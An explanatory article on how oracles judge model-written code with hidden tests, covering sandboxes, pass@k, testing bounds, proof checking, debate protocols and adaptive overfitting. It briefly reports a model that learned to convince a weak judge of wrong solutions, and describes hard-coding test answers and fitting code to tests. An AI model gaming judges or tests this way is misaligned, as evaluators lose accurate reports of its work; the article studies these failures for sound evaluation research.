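# Checking model-written code against hidden data: how oracles score language models and what limits them at scale

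## What it means to check code against hidden data

An oracle is a program that judges other programs using data their authors have not seen. It runs or queries a submitted program and returns a verdict without showing the data. The verdict is usually "accepted" or "rejected", sometimes with a reason or a score. Programming contests have long judged human contestants this way, and people who test language models have adopted the method and most of the contest vocabulary.

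Running a program on tests is a better check than comparing its text with a known good solution, because two programs can share almost no text and still do the same thing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex, measured how closely Codex's programs resembled a reference solution and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. The paper evaluated the programs by running them on tests instead, which has since become the usual practice.

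### Who can see what

The model reads a problem statement, which describes the input format, the required output and usually one or two sample cases. It then writes a program, called the solver. The oracle scores the solver against hidden tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs or some other check on the result. The evaluator, a person or laboratory that wants to know how good the model is, reads the score.

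The model never receives the hidden tests. The oracle runs the model's code on them and checks the output, without analyzing why the code works. Not all evaluators can see the tests either. Chen and colleagues wrote their own problems and tests, so they could look up why any program failed. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) had no access to the tests used in *CODEELO*, a benchmark that submits model-written code to the contest site Codeforces, and relied on the site's verdicts.

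The solver usually reads the hidden inputs while it runs, because it needs them to compute its answers. It does not receive the expected outputs, and a well-built oracle prevents it from passing the inputs back to the model.

### Why hide the data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the test problems or their answers. The model may then get a perfect score by reproducing those answers, even if it can't solve new problems. Codex was trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, where Chen and colleagues found more than ten repositories of solutions to Codeforces problems, so they wrote 164 new problems by hand.

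Anyone who can read a test file can hard-code the answers by writing a program that looks up each input in a table and prints the stored output. The program passes every test without solving the problem. Tuning is subtler and can happen without bad intent. An author who revises a program until the visible tests pass has fitted it to those tests, so passing them is weak evidence that it works on other inputs.

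Tests hidden from a model when it writes code may still have been in its training data. Chen and colleagues' prompts to Codex contained only a function's header and description, not the tests. But they also published the tests, so the developers of any later model could have collected them as training data.

### One judging run

Kattis, a platform for contests and programming courses, stores each problem as a package. The older version of its *Problem Package Format* shows what an oracle needs. A package must contain the problem statement, secret test data, at least one solution that the judges know to be correct, and a program that checks whether the test inputs are valid. It may also contain deliberately wrong or too slow solutions, which the oracle should reject.

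Checking begins with compilation, and a solver that fails to compile is not run. Kattis typically limits compilation to 60 seconds and source code to 128 KiB.

Next the oracle puts the solver in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. Chen and colleagues used one because generated programs are often incorrect and GitHub is known to contain malicious programs. Their sandbox was meant to stop a program from altering the host machine, staying on it after the run, reading sensitive resources or sending data out. It emulated the host's resources, and a firewall blocked every connection that the experiment did not need. *SandboxEval* (2025), which tests such environments, points out that machine-learning researchers may not even know how their host machine is configured. An oracle's sandbox also has to protect the tests, because they are no longer hidden if the solver can open the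 file of expected answers.

The solver then runs once for each test. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), the rules for teams at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, specify a new instance of the program for each test case, so a solver cannot keep results in memory from one case to the next. The oracle stops any run that exceeds its limits; typical Kattis settings are 2,048 MiB of memory and 8 MiB of output. The time limit protects the machine, but it also forces the solver's author to find an efficient algorithm, because many contest problems are easy to solve slowly.

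The oracle now compares the output with the expected answer. Kattis' default method splits both into tokens and compares them one by one, ignoring differences in spacing. If the problem's author has set a numerical tolerance, it also accepts 3.14000000e-2 where the answer file has 0.0314.

Finally, the judge issues a verdict. A submission normally has to pass every test, and Kattis by default stops at the first failure. ICPC teams receive one of five responses: Accepted, Wrong Answer, Time Limit Exceeded, Runtime Error (the program crashed) or Compiler Error. The Universal Cup, a team contest series, gives no partial scores and adds the label Judgement Failed for when the judge itself is broken. Kattis also supports scoring problems, in which an accepted program receives a numerical score.

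### Forms of oracle

Oracles differ mainly in their ground truth, the data or rule that settles whether an output is correct.

**Fixed hidden tests** are a list of inputs, each with its expected output. They are simple and repeatable, but they are reliable only when every input has one right answer.

**A checker** is a program that decides whether an output is valid when several outputs are correct. Contest sites call it a special judge. Quan and colleagues drew 100 contest problems at random and found that 30 needed one. In their example, the solver must copy one letter of a string over another so that the result has as few distinct rearrangements as possible. Given "abc", the strings "abb", "acc" and "aac" are all correct, so comparing the output with a single stored answer can reject a correct solution. A checker avoids this, but it is a second program that someone has to write correctly.

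**An interactor** is a judge program that holds hidden data and answers the solver's questions while the solver runs. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, explained in a guide for contestants that the interactor's output becomes the solver's input, and the other way round. In his sample problem, the interactor holds a hidden whole number between 1 and 1,000,000, and the solver can ask up to 25 questions of the form "is it less than this?" Halving the range each time finds the number in 20 questions.

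A newer form is a **reference program** that the model can run but not read. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a finished program and its documentation and asks for a new program that behaves identically. The correct output for any input is whatever the original produces, and the model can find it by running the original, whose file permissions allow execution only. Grading still relies on hidden tests, which compare the two programs' behaviour.

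With **a proof checker**, the author submits a program and a formal proof that it meets a written specification, and the checker verifies each step of the proof. An accepted proof applies to every input the specification covers, and there are no test answers to memorise. This helps only if the specification correctly describes what the program should do.

### A worked example

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of interactive contest problems, illustrates the interactor with a small puzzle. The interactor holds the array 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The solver knows the array has eight positions, each holding a 0 or a 1, and must find the third zero. It may ask for the sum of any unbroken stretch of positions.

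The sum of a stretch is the number of ones in it, so the length minus the sum is the number of zeros. The solver can therefore query the first half to count its zeros, keep the half that contains the third zero, and repeat.

| Positions asked about | Sum | Zeros among them | Where the third zero can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2 | 2 | 5 to 8 |
| 1–6 | 3 | 3 | 5 or 6 |
| 1–5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The solver finds position 5 after three questions and prints it. The full-size contest problem, listed on the judge site Luogu as *CF1520F1 Guess the K-th Zero (Easy version)*, has up to 200,000 positions and allows 20 questions, not counting the final answer. The same halving method, also the USACO Guide's solution, needs at most 18 questions.

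### The acceptance rule

Li and colleagues state the rule for interactive problems exactly. Let x be the hidden data, Π the protocol (the permitted forms of message and the conditions for stopping), B the budget of questions, τ the full record of questions and replies, and a the final answer. Write Q(τ) for the number of questions that count against the budget. Then the oracle returns

*Accepted if and only if τ conforms to Π, Q(τ) ≤ B, and a is correct for x.*

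In every other case the oracle returns Rejected. Suppose the budget in the example is three queries. A solver that queries positions one at a time from the left also finds the third zero, but it needs five queries, so the oracle rejects it. The oracle also rejects a solver that queries the sum of positions 6 to 4, which breaks the protocol, and one that makes the right three queries but prints the wrong answer, 6. For an ordinary problem without queries, the first two conditions only require the program to print its output in the right format, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the third. The rule applies to each test separately. Li and colleagues generated 100 tests per problem where no official test package was available, and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all.

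Passing one test is weak evidence that a program is correct. A program that makes no queries and always prints 5 satisfies the rule on the array above. Many tests make such luck unlikely, and an adaptive interactor can rule it out. A non-adaptive interactor fixes the hidden data before the run, while an adaptive one may change the data during the run as long as its earlier replies stay true. If a solver stops after two queries, when positions 5 and 6 both remain possible, and guesses 5, it is right on the fixed array. But an adaptive interactor could switch to 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which gives the same sums for positions 1–4 and 1–6 but has its third zero at position 6. To be sure of passing, the solver has to query until only one answer is possible. The Codeforces version of this puzzle is non-adaptive, but ICPC warns its teams that a judge program may adapt to their output.

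### When the verdict is wrong

A false acceptance is a wrong program that the oracle accepts, usually because the program fails only on inputs the tests don't include. A false rejection is a correct program that the oracle rejects. The expected output may be wrong, the tests may require something the problem statement doesn't mention, or the oracle may use a plain comparison where the problem needs a checker. A slow machine can also push a correct program past the time limit.

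Accepting fewer wrong programs need not mean rejecting more correct ones. Adding a valid hidden test with the right expected answer can catch more wrong programs without failing any correct program that runs in time. The trade-off appears when the judgement of correctness is uncertain. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studies code for which no oracle exists. Its method runs the program on generated inputs, asks a language model whether each output fits the written specification, and accepts the program if a large enough share of the answers are favourable. Raising that threshold makes the method accept less wrong code but reject more correct code.

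"The false acceptance rate" can mean either the share of wrong programs that are accepted or the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 submissions are correct, and an oracle accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, it falsely accepts 45 programs. That is 5% of the wrong programs but 31% of the accepted ones (45 of 145). The second number is the one that matters to someone who plans to use the accepted programs, and it rises as the model gets weaker, even if the oracle stays the same.

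### From verdicts to a score: pass@k

Models give different programs on different tries, so evaluators sample several. The usual summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is accepted. Drawing exactly k programs per problem and checking whether any passes gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute

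*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),*

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no accepted program. Since any group of k independent samples is as good as any other, the average over groups is an unbiased estimate: it comes out neither too high nor too low over many repetitions. With ten samples, three of them accepted, and k = 5, the fraction is 21/252 and pass@5 is about 0.92.

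Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which uses the measured success rate c/n and gives 0.83 here, is biased. For k above 1, its result is too low on average because (1 − p)^k curves upward as p changes, so chance errors in the measured rate do not cancel. With n = k = 5 and one accepted program, the simpler formula gives 0.67, while the proper formula gives 1 because the group of five contains an accepted program.

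A high pass@k depends on both the model and the oracle. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem and tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues used the model's own confidence to choose among the 100 samples, it solved 44.5%. A user without an oracle gets a result closer to 44.5% than to 77.5%.

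Large k also magnifies the effect of false acceptances. If a model never solves a problem, but each of its wrong programs has an independent 1% chance of passing the tests, its pass@100 on that problem is 63%.

### Questions and submissions

Questions at run time and submissions to the oracle both request information about hidden data. The solver sends questions while it runs, under a budget set by the problem, and receives the replies itself. A submission requests a verdict on a whole program, and the verdict goes to whoever submitted it. In the worked example, the solver sent three questions within a single submission. Over 100 such tests, it would send 300 questions, and the submitter would receive one verdict.

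Limits on submissions are separate from the question budget. ICPC adds 20 penalty minutes for each incorrect submission on a problem that the team later solves, unless the submission failed to compile. Quan and colleagues allowed each model eight submissions per problem. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, a model can query the reference program while it is still writing its code, before submitting anything. These queries show how the reference program behaves, but not which behaviours the hidden tests will check.

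How the code's author uses verdicts also matters. The formula for pass@k assumes independent samples, each written without knowing the others' results. Adaptive submissions, each chosen using earlier verdicts, break that assumption, so Li and colleagues report repeated revision under a separate name, refine@k. Each adaptive submission also gives the author a little information about the hidden tests.

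## Theory: what can be concluded about a program without reading it

A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and no oracle can run it on more than a tiny fraction of them. If the test inputs are random, we can use probability theory to work out exactly what those runs establish. Stronger conclusions require information beyond inputs and outputs, such as a property that every correct answer must have, or evidence that the author supplies with the answer.

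### Random tests

Suppose a program gives wrong outputs on a fraction e of all inputs, and the oracle draws n test inputs independently and at random. The program survives one test with probability 1 − e, and all of them with probability

*(1 − e)^n.*

With e = 0.01, it passes 100 tests 37% of the time and 300 tests 5% of the time.

A language model can write thousands of candidates for one problem, and every wrong candidate is another chance of a false acceptance. Let N candidates each be wrong on at least a fraction e of inputs. The chance that at least one of them passes is no more than the sum of their separate chances, N(1 − e)^n, even if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Since 1 − e is never more than exp(−e), this chance does not exceed a tolerated risk d when

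*n ≥ ln(N/d) / e.*

With d = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of tests:

| Wrong candidates (N) | Tests for e = 0.01 | Tests for e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 99,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,680 | 168,000 |

A million candidates need less than six times as many tests as one candidate, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The rarity of the errors matters more, since the oracle needs a hundred times as many tests to catch errors that are a hundred times rarer.

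A program with an error rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. This does not mean that a program that passes is 95% likely to be correct. A program that is wrong on one input in 10,000 passes 97% of the time. The formula also applies only if the candidates existed before the oracle returned any verdict on these tests, so it does not cover adaptive submissions.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems, has an average of 246 generated tests per problem, which together run 99.6% of the lines in the reference programs. That many independent random draws would exclude only error rates above about 1.2%, at the same 5% risk. The benchmark also uses generators that target awkward cases a random generator seldom produces, such as an empty list or a sum that only just overflows. A fault that appears on a single 64-bit value could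 go undetected through centuries of random testing at a billion runs per second. A hand-picked test finds such a fault in one run, provided that someone thinks of it. Tests that run every line can still miss it, because a line can work on one input and fail on another.

The fraction e also depends on who chooses the inputs. Suppose a route planner fails on every journey that includes a ferry, and such journeys make up 0.1% of the pool from which tests are drawn but 20% of user requests. The planner passes 300 random tests with probability 0.999^300, about 74%, but fails one user request in five. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an author can also plant a fault that provably escapes any feasible amount of black-box testing, by tying it to an input that nobody else can find.

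### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this assumes that someone can tell a right output from a wrong one. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker pointed out that often nobody can. People write many programs because they don't know the answer, and other programs produce more output than anyone could check. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem, where a "test oracle" is any source of judgement about an output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey by Earl Barr and colleagues, distinguishes four such sources: a written specification, other runs or versions of the program, signs of failure that are wrong for almost any program (such as a crash), and people.

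Contest judges usually treat the outputs of a second program, the reference solution, as ground truth. This works as long as the two programs do not share a mistake. If the same language model wrote both, or both authors misread the problem in the same way, the programs can produce the same wrong answer, and the oracle will accept it.

Metamorphic testing needs no reference solution. The tester looks for a relation that must hold between the outputs for different inputs, and checks the relation instead of the outputs. Take a program that computes the shortest distance between two junctions in a large road network without one-way streets. Nobody has the right distance on file, but some facts about it are certain:

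- The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.
- Doubling the length of every road doubles the distance.
- Adding a road never makes the distance longer.

If the program returns 412 km in one direction and 409 km in the other, at least one output is wrong, though the tester cannot tell which. A program that counts roads instead of adding up their lengths passes the first test but fails the second, and a program that always prints 0 passes all three. A violated relation therefore proves a fault, but how much a pass shows depends on which relations the tester thought of.

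### Checking one output at a time

In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan asked how to check that a program's output on a given input is right. This is easier than showing that the program is right on every input, and it is usually all a user needs. Unlike the special judge of a contest site, their checker may run the suspect program again on inputs it chooses. With high probability, it must approve if the program is correct on all inputs and object if the output in hand is wrong. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to take less time than solving the problem, so that it could not be just another solver with its own bugs.

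In one example, a program reports that two networks of dots and lines, G and H, are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The checker tosses a coin and shuffles the labels of G on heads or H on tails. It then runs the program to test whether the shuffled network matches G. If G and H are different, a correct program always answers yes on heads and no on tails. If they are the same network under different labels, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one it came from, so the program's answer agrees with the coin only half the time. A false claim therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

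The checker works on whatever input the user supplies, so the tests no longer need to resemble real use. But it has to run every time the program does, and only some problems have a known checker that is fast enough.

Matrix multiplication has a very fast one, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Someone claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns. The test runs as follows:

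1. Choose a random list r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives ABr without ever computing AB.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if the two results are equal, and otherwise reject.

A correct C always passes, and a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, at least one of its entries differs from the true product, and one number in r multiplies that entry. Switching this number between 0 and 1 changes the discrepancy in that row, so at most one of the two settings can make the discrepancy zero.

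For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the author claims 51 in the last place. With r = (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), so the test rejects. With r = (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the test misses the error. Two of the four possible lists expose the error.

An author who knew in advance that r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column. The random list is hidden data, like a contest judge's secret tests, with the advantage that the judge can make a new one for every claim.

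Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times (*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, 2017), which takes about 3n² multiplications of numbers. Twenty rounds cut the error to one in a million. The checker can also reduce the error by drawing the entries of r from a larger set. *Maverick* (2026) applies the test to language-model computations that a client has handed to an outside server. It works in a finite number system F, where a wrong product passes with probability at most 1 divided by the size of F, so one round is enough if F is large. But checking the product of a matrix and a single list takes about as long as computing it.

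### What multiplication costs

The schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. For n = 10,000 that is a trillion, while 20 rounds of Freivalds' test take six billion.

Faster methods narrow this gap, and until November 2026 nobody could rule out that they would close it. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969, and later work lowered it to about 2.371. Many researchers expected it to reach 2, the lowest possible value because any method has to write out n² numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a proof in early October that the exponent is at most 9/4, then added the matching lower bound on 24 November, with a version of the result written for the proof checker Lean. Between those dates, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*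 (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a proof of the upper bound that uses different tools and holds over every field, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplied an explicit algorithm, which OpenAI's proof had not.

The lower bound implies that Freivalds' test takes less computation than any method of computing the product. The reduction factor grows as n^(1/4), reaching 10 at n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

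This saving depends on random choices. Künnemann (2018), in *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm*, described an equally fast test without randomness as an open problem. He found that a method without randomness can detect errors in close to n² time when between 1 and n entries are wrong. The hard cases have many errors, which can cancel one another out. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) answers the question for matrices of real numbers by establishing that checking without randomness has the same running-time exponent as multiplying.

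### Certificates and machine-checked proofs

For some problems, the author can supply evidence, called a certificate, along with the answer. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader can check without questioning the author.

A program that finds the shortest route through a road network can also print a proof that its answer is right, so the oracle needs neither a stored answer nor trust in the program's author. Along with the route, the program prints a number for every junction, which it claims is the distance from the start. The oracle checks that the route's length equals the destination's number, that the start's number is 0, and that no road joins two junctions whose numbers differ by more than the road's length. If these checks pass, driving along a road can never raise the number by more than the distance driven,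 so no route to the destination can be shorter than the destination's number. The printed route has exactly that length, so it is a shortest route.

A machine-checked proof covers every input that the specification allows, whereas a certificate covers only one output. In *VeriContest*, a specification consists of preconditions, which define the permitted inputs, and postconditions, which define how the output must relate to the input. A tool called Verus checks a proof that a Rust program meets the specification. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why, as long as the checker has no loopholes. Verus normally lets an author declare a property true without proving it, so Xie and colleagues ran it with an option that forbids this.

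The specification and the checker must still be trusted. Xie and colleagues require the specification to be sound, meaning that every correct program satisfies it, and complete, meaning that every program that satisfies it is correct. An unsound specification leads to false rejections, and an incomplete one leads to false acceptances, even though the accepted programs have valid proofs.

An incomplete specification can accept wrong answers, as happened with LeetCode problem 34. The program has to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, and return −1 twice if the number is absent. The original specification did not require each returned position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. Xie and colleagues found the gap by turning postconditions into runnable programs and feeding them wrong outputs. The method worked for 85% of the postconditions,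 and they reviewed the rest manually. Together, the two checks exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, although experts had already reviewed the specifications for incompleteness.

Specifications written by models have more gaps. In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one model write programs that produce wrong outputs allowed by another model's specifications. They added these outputs to an existing benchmark, whose test suites grew more than 83-fold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 68.78% at writing specifications on the original tests and 44.44% on the enlarged ones.

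Testing is therefore still needed to check the specification, and it can still miss rare cases. This is nevertheless an improvement, because a specification is usually much shorter than the proof (at most 220 lines in *VeriContest*, where proofs run to 1,769), and once it is repaired, every later submission is checked against the repaired version.

A gap between the formal statement and the intended one is not always a mistake. The computer-checked version of OpenAI's matrix result covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the written theorem also allows division. As Maier explains, this hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields one can remove divisions without changing it. But a person had to read the formal statement to notice the difference, because the proof checker could only confirm what was in the file.

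### Interactive proofs

Many tasks have neither a short certificate nor a complete specification, and the author may be far more capable than the judge. Complexity theorists have studied this situation since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with little, and the verifier may ask questions and toss coins. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) sets out two requirements that go back to Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff. The verifier must almost always accept a true claim from an honest prover (completeness) and almost always reject a false claim, whatever the prover does (soundness). Blum and Kannan's coin-tossing check has the same structure, with the program being checked as the prover.

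Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) can check any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. *State of the Art Report* (2023) also describes a weaker kind of proof, called an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Zero-knowledge versions let the prover convince the verifier without revealing the evidence.

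Shamir's theorem assumes that the computation has an exact mathematical description. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts a legal contract. Whether a clause is clear depends on human judgement. To the verifier, that judgement is a black box, which can be queried but not inspected. The main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult a black box. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory also models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, while a person who reviews a model's answer makes mistakes.

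*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) recovers part of the guarantee for a single prover. It requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers change. Suppose a result rests on 10,000 human judgements and survives changes to 1% of them. To prove something false, the prover must falsify more than 100 judgements, and by the formula for random tests, about 300 spot checks will catch at least one of these with 95% probability. The full protocol is more complicated, because the prover must also show that it asked the questions the computation required.

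The restriction is necessary because if the result depends on every single answer, the verifier has to check them all. Earlier work that Chen, Kalai and Xi cite proves that no general method avoids this. Contracts can be like this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest building in redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

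### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different remedy in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models take opposite sides, and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides who is right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with code review in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model submits a large change to a program, and a second claims that one function returns a wrong value on a particular input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one call to a library. The first then cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version behaves differently from the documented one. The judge now has to look up one version number, without reading the rest of the code.

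Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made of s logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either agrees or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and three more bits for the gate's claimed output and two inputs. For about a million gates, the total is 23 bits. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob always finds an error if there is one.

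**Doubly-efficient debate** does not assume that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In the 2023 protocols, the honest debater needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, and still wins against a dishonest opponent with any amount of computing power. In the simplest version, one debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task.

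For this to work, the model must be able to write out reasoning that a person could in principle check from start to finish, and to predict how people would judge each step. Where people's judgements vary, the result must also not depend too sharply on them. If shifting every judgement's probability by some small amount shifts the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much, the number of judgements needed grows with K². This number stays fixed as the task gets longer, but it is not small. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. That is not an estimate of what a practical system would need, because the proof only requires the number to be fixed, and the authors' computer-checked version uses other constants.

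The prover-estimator paper, whose authors include all three from the earlier work, raises the main practical objection. Writing out the full argument for a large program means documenting how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Recursive debate avoids that by expanding only the disputed branch of the argument, but it has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run a standard primality test and be confident that a factor exists. But neither of them can find it, so Bob cannot say which range to examine, and the debate fails to expose Alice's false claim.

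In **prover-estimator debate**, Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's subclaims and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer. In the example, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. If Alice knows no better than Bob where the factor is, the range she picks is very likely empty, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. A second round leaves an error of about 0.01. Alice's reward is proportional to the error, so she earns almost nothing by obfuscating.

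The theorem shows that an honest Alice comes out ahead against any Bob if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is stable. It also shows that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, and the argument is stable when ρ is small. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ = 4.

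Stability is a demanding condition for software, because a program is often correct only if every part of it is. A claim that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ = q, and the protocol then saves nothing over reading the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues again propose redundancy, with Alice supplying enough overlapping tests that the case for her code does not rest on any one of them. Correct programs without such support lose the debate, which makes the protocol prone to false rejections by design. The theory is also still being revised. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and repaired it, and the corrected paper, dated July 2026, lists them as co-authors.

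Recent experiments have tested debate in simpler formats than the ones these theorems cover. The closest to program checking is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used 976 contest problems and 120 logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model acted as judge. Compared with hearing only the proposer's side, debate raised the judge's score (an average over correct and incorrect answers) by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It had no effect in the other two. Debate helped only where the critic told right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few to base a general rule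 on. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the verdicts of a weaker judge, using mathematics problems with known answers so that accuracy could be measured. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong solutions, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training against the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate remains second best wherever ground truth exists. The critic had to be limited to at most 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was correct.

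Debate helps people more reliably than it helps weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 participants on unfamiliar science and technology topics, with the mix chosen so that about half began with a mistaken belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer did not improve it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. For a choice between two answers, 57.6% is still much too low to rely on, and far from the certainty that the theorems guarantee for a judge who makes no mistakes.

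### Models that prove their answers

The remaining approach trains a single model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed these self-proving models in 2024. They demonstrated the idea on greatest common divisors, where the proof can be very short. For 84 and 30, the model answers 6 and adds the multipliers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

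Soundness is the stronger guarantee because it holds for every input and every prover, including a badly trained or dishonest model. Completeness holds only on average over the kind of inputs the model was trained for, so on some inputs the model may have the right answer and fail to prove it. An oracle built this way would make false rejections but almost no false acceptances.

The main objection is that somebody has to design the verifier first. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) makes this point and trains verifiers instead of writing them by hand. That extends the idea to tasks without a known proof system, but a trained verifier can miss errors that a hand-built one would catch. Chen, Kalai and Xi note that self-proving models address computations that already have interactive proofs, which leaves out anything that depends on human judgement.

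Proof checkers such as Verus can serve as the verifier for code, and *VeriContest* measures how well general-purpose models can use them. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the ten models that Xie and colleagues tested, wrote correct programs for 97.51% of the problems. It wrote successful proofs for 13.82%, and produced specification, program and proof together for 6.76%. An oracle that accepted only proved programs would have rejected most of the correct code this model wrote.

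## Theory: how much hidden data the verdicts give away

Models can rarely prove their code correct, so most oracles still rely on hidden tests, which become less reliable with repeated use. Every verdict depends on the hidden tests, so an author who revises a submission using earlier verdicts can fit it to those tests without seeing them, much as one can with visible tests. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

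### Bits per verdict

An accept-or-reject verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, and k verdicts carry at most k bits. Predictable verdicts carry less, for example about 0.08 bits on average if one submission in a hundred passes. A verdict chosen from ICPC's five responses carries up to 2.3 bits. A score that counts how many of 500 problems a model solved has 501 possible values and carries up to 9 bits.

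The number of bits of feedback limits how many different programs an author could submit next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) turn this into a guarantee in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of k bits of feedback, so an author who follows a fixed procedure has at most 2^k possible next submissions. If each of these would fool the tests with probability at most β, the author's actual submission will fool them with probability at most 2^k × β.

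This argument extends the earlier formula for random tests, n ≥ ln(N/d)/e, to adaptive submissions. N now counts every program the author might submit under any sequence of verdicts. Suppose an author sends up to 1,000 programs for one problem and stops at the first acceptance. Until then every verdict is "rejected", so the list of programs is in effect fixed in advance and N is only 1,000. As before, with 990 tests, the risk of accepting a program with a 1% error rate stays below 5%.

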